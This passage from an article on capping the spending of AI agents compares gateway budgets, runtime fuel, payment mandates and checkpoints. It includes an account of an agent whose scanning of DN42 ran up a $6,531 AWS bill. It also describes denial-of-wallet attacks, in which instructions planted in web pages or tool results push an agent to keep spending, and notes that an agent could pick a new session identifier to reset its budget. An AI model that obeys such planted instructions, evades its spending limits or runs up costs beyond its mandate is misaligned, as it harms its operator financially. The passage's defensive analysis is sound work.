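LiteLLM's counters also expire after one hour by default, so the count for a longer session may restart from zero. The caller supplies the session identifier, so an agent that chooses its own could start a new session whenever its budget ran out. Step limits, which agent frameworks commonly offer, are weaker still. Khan tested three of them as spending caps, and with all three, spending exceeded 2 cents in every one of 30 runs.

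Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has announced a gateway for the models it sells. In *AWS re:Invent*, Goldstuck quotes chief executive Matt Garman as saying that the gateway enforces each budget "before a request ever gets to the model". According to ITPro's *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* (2026), administrators can set different limits for different groups of employees. These budgets limit each group's total spending, but one faulty script could use up a group's whole budget.

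A meter in the runtime, the software that executes the script, counts computation instead of money. Wasmtime and some other runtimes for WebAssembly, a compact code format for running programs in isolation, can give a program a fixed amount of "fuel". Most instructions use one unit, and the program stops when the fuel runs out. This works well against endless loops, as gas does on Ethereum. But a script may use only a few thousand instructions, and therefore little fuel, to request a model answer that costs $1, so the host software has to add the price of each outside call.

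A cap can also apply to payments. In x402, a protocol for automatic payments on the web, a service answers a request with its price, and the agent's wallet signs a payment before the service does the work. Payment mandates, such as those in Google's Agent Payments Protocol, are signed statements of what an agent may buy, and they can include a maximum price. These limits hold even if the agent's software is faulty, as long as the agent can't sign new authorisations. They don't cover services that send a bill later, and they don't show whether a purchase was useful.

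A limit on each payment doesn't limit the total. Albergotti (2026), in *AI makes mistakes, too*, describes how his coding agent got stuck reviewing the same data in a loop while he was travelling. He had never limited the number of automatic top-ups to his account, and OpenAI added $5 at a time, sometimes more than 20 times a day, charging him just under $500 in total.

| Cap | What it counts | What it misses |
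|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's per-run controller | Model tokens in one run | Hosted tools, and workers in other processes |
| Agent Contracts | Tokens, calls, time and money for each agent | Costs that nobody reports to it |
| LiteLLM's session budget | Finished model calls that pass through the gateway | Calls in progress, and calls that bypass the gateway |
| WebAssembly fuel | Instructions | The price of outside services |
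| Payment authorisation | Payments from one wallet | Services that bill later |

### Bills that arrive late

Cloud services usually charge after use, and their spending figures can be hours old. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is a first-hand account by a member of DN42, a hobbyist network whose members practise running internet infrastructure. On 9 May 2026, an AI agent asked to join DN42 to create an index of the network for its operator, which would have involved scanning the network. The agent used AWS servers, and the operator's bill came to $6,531.30.

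The agent's first message mentioned two restrictions, neither of which limited spending. Its instructions didn't allow it to write code in git repositories, and its AWS key would expire the following week. An expired key stops the agent from starting new servers, but servers already running continue to cost money.

Lan Tian published the account on 13 May. If the whole bill built up between the agent's first message and that date, it grew by about $60 an hour. At that rate, an owner whose spending figures are eight hours old would miss about $480, and one who gets daily totals could miss more than $1,400. If an alert arrives at night, the owner may not see it for several more hours.

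OpenAI warns that its project spending limits may not take effect immediately, that alerts don't stop requests, and that its cost records show only daily totals. AWS's new gateway is meant to show model spending within minutes. With a five-minute delay, a script spending $60 an hour would spend $5 before that spending became visible.

When the agent's software starts a server, it can avoid the delay by reserving the cost of running it for its maximum lifetime, as a tool contract would count it. Charges for data sent out of the cloud are harder to reserve because they depend on what the server does. For example, a server that sends one gigabit per second for a day transfers 10,800 gigabytes, which would cost $972 at $0.09 per gigabyte. The owner can bound this cost by limiting the server's transfer speed or total traffic.

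Billing figures can also be far too high. In July 2026, a pricing error in AWS's system for estimating bills showed some customers charges of billions or trillions of dollars. TechSpot's *AWS billing goes haywire* (2026) describes a customer who had never paid more than 2 cents a month and received an alert for $1.5 billion. A cap that shut down servers based on those figures would have stopped services that were well within budget.

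### Stopping halfway

Even a cap that never overshoots can stop a script at a bad moment. Suppose an agent has $500 to book a flight for $300 and a hotel for $250. It books the flight, the cap blocks the hotel, and the owner has a ticket but nowhere to stay. Ethereum would undo the first purchase automatically, but a script can't undo an airline booking or unsend a message. It may be able to cancel the flight if the airline allows it.

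One solution is to check the static bound before the script starts. The two bookings cost $550, so the software refuses the trip before spending anything. But this check also rejects many runs that would have stayed within the cap. The ticket script from earlier sections costs at most $3.61 on an ordinary day, but its bound is $32.61, so an owner with a $10 cap could never run it.

Checking smaller units of work avoids most of this loss. Each ticket costs at most $0.163, so the software can reserve that amount before starting one. Suppose the cap is $5, every ticket is urgent, and the carrier rejects the first two attempts to send each text. After completing 30 tickets, the script has spent $4.90. The next ticket could bring the total to $5.063, so the software stops before starting it. If it had reserved money for one call at a time, it would have read ticket 31, made one failed attempt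 to text the engineer, and then stopped.

The owner can also reserve part of the cap for clean-up. With a $5 cap and $0.50 reserved, the main work stops at $4.50, and the rest can pay to save the results, shut down servers and tell the owner where the script stopped. The clean-up needs its own bound, and it should be ordinary code, because another agent loop might spend the reserve before finishing.

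Checkpoints record finished work so that a later run can continue from there. If the script records each ticket it finishes, the owner can raise the cap and restart from the next one. A crash between sending a message and recording it may cause the restarted script to send the message twice. If the script records the message first, a crash before sending may cause the restarted script to skip a message that never went out. Many payment services make it safe to repeat a request by accepting a unique label with each one and ignoring a second request with the same label.

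Reserving money for a whole unit of work suits steps that are useful only together, such as booking a flight and a hotel, while checkpoints suit long lists of separate items. Any script that rents equipment needs money set aside for clean-up, even if it uses checkpoints, because a server can keep running after the script stops.

### Inputs that run up the bill

An outsider may try to make an agent spend money, which security researchers call a denial-of-wallet attack. The attacker can send very long messages, or put instructions in a web page or tool result for the agent to call its tools again. A hard puzzle planted in a document can lead a reasoning model to produce thousands of hidden tokens, even if the final answer is short.

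Khan concedes that a crafted input could also exceed the reservation. Khan's method for Anthropic's models estimates tokens from the length of the request in bytes and then doubles the result. In the worst case in *Token Budgets*, which used nested tool descriptions, the real count was 1.88 times the estimate before doubling, so the reservation was only 6% larger than needed.

A working cap limits the loss, but an attacker can still use up the budget and stop the service for everyone else. Suppose a company caps its spending on support tickets at $50 a day and normally handles 1,000 tickets at $0.02 each. An attacker who can make a ticket cost $2 needs only 25 tickets to use up the day's money. If the company also caps each ticket at $0.10, those 25 tickets cost $2.50 and the other customers still get answers. The attacker would then need 500 tickets, so the company should also limit how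 many each customer can send.

The DN42 agent talked to strangers who had little reason to save its operator money. Lan Tian's account has sections on gaslighting the agent and on wasting its outgoing AWS traffic, which suggests that some DN42 members tried to raise the bill. The account also discusses scanning a range of 2¹²⁰ addresses. At a billion addresses a second, the scan would take about 42 billion billion years, so a simple bound calculated beforehand would have ruled it out.

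An agent that accepts input from strangers should not be able to raise its own spending cap. If it can, an attacker only has to convince it that the job needs more money.
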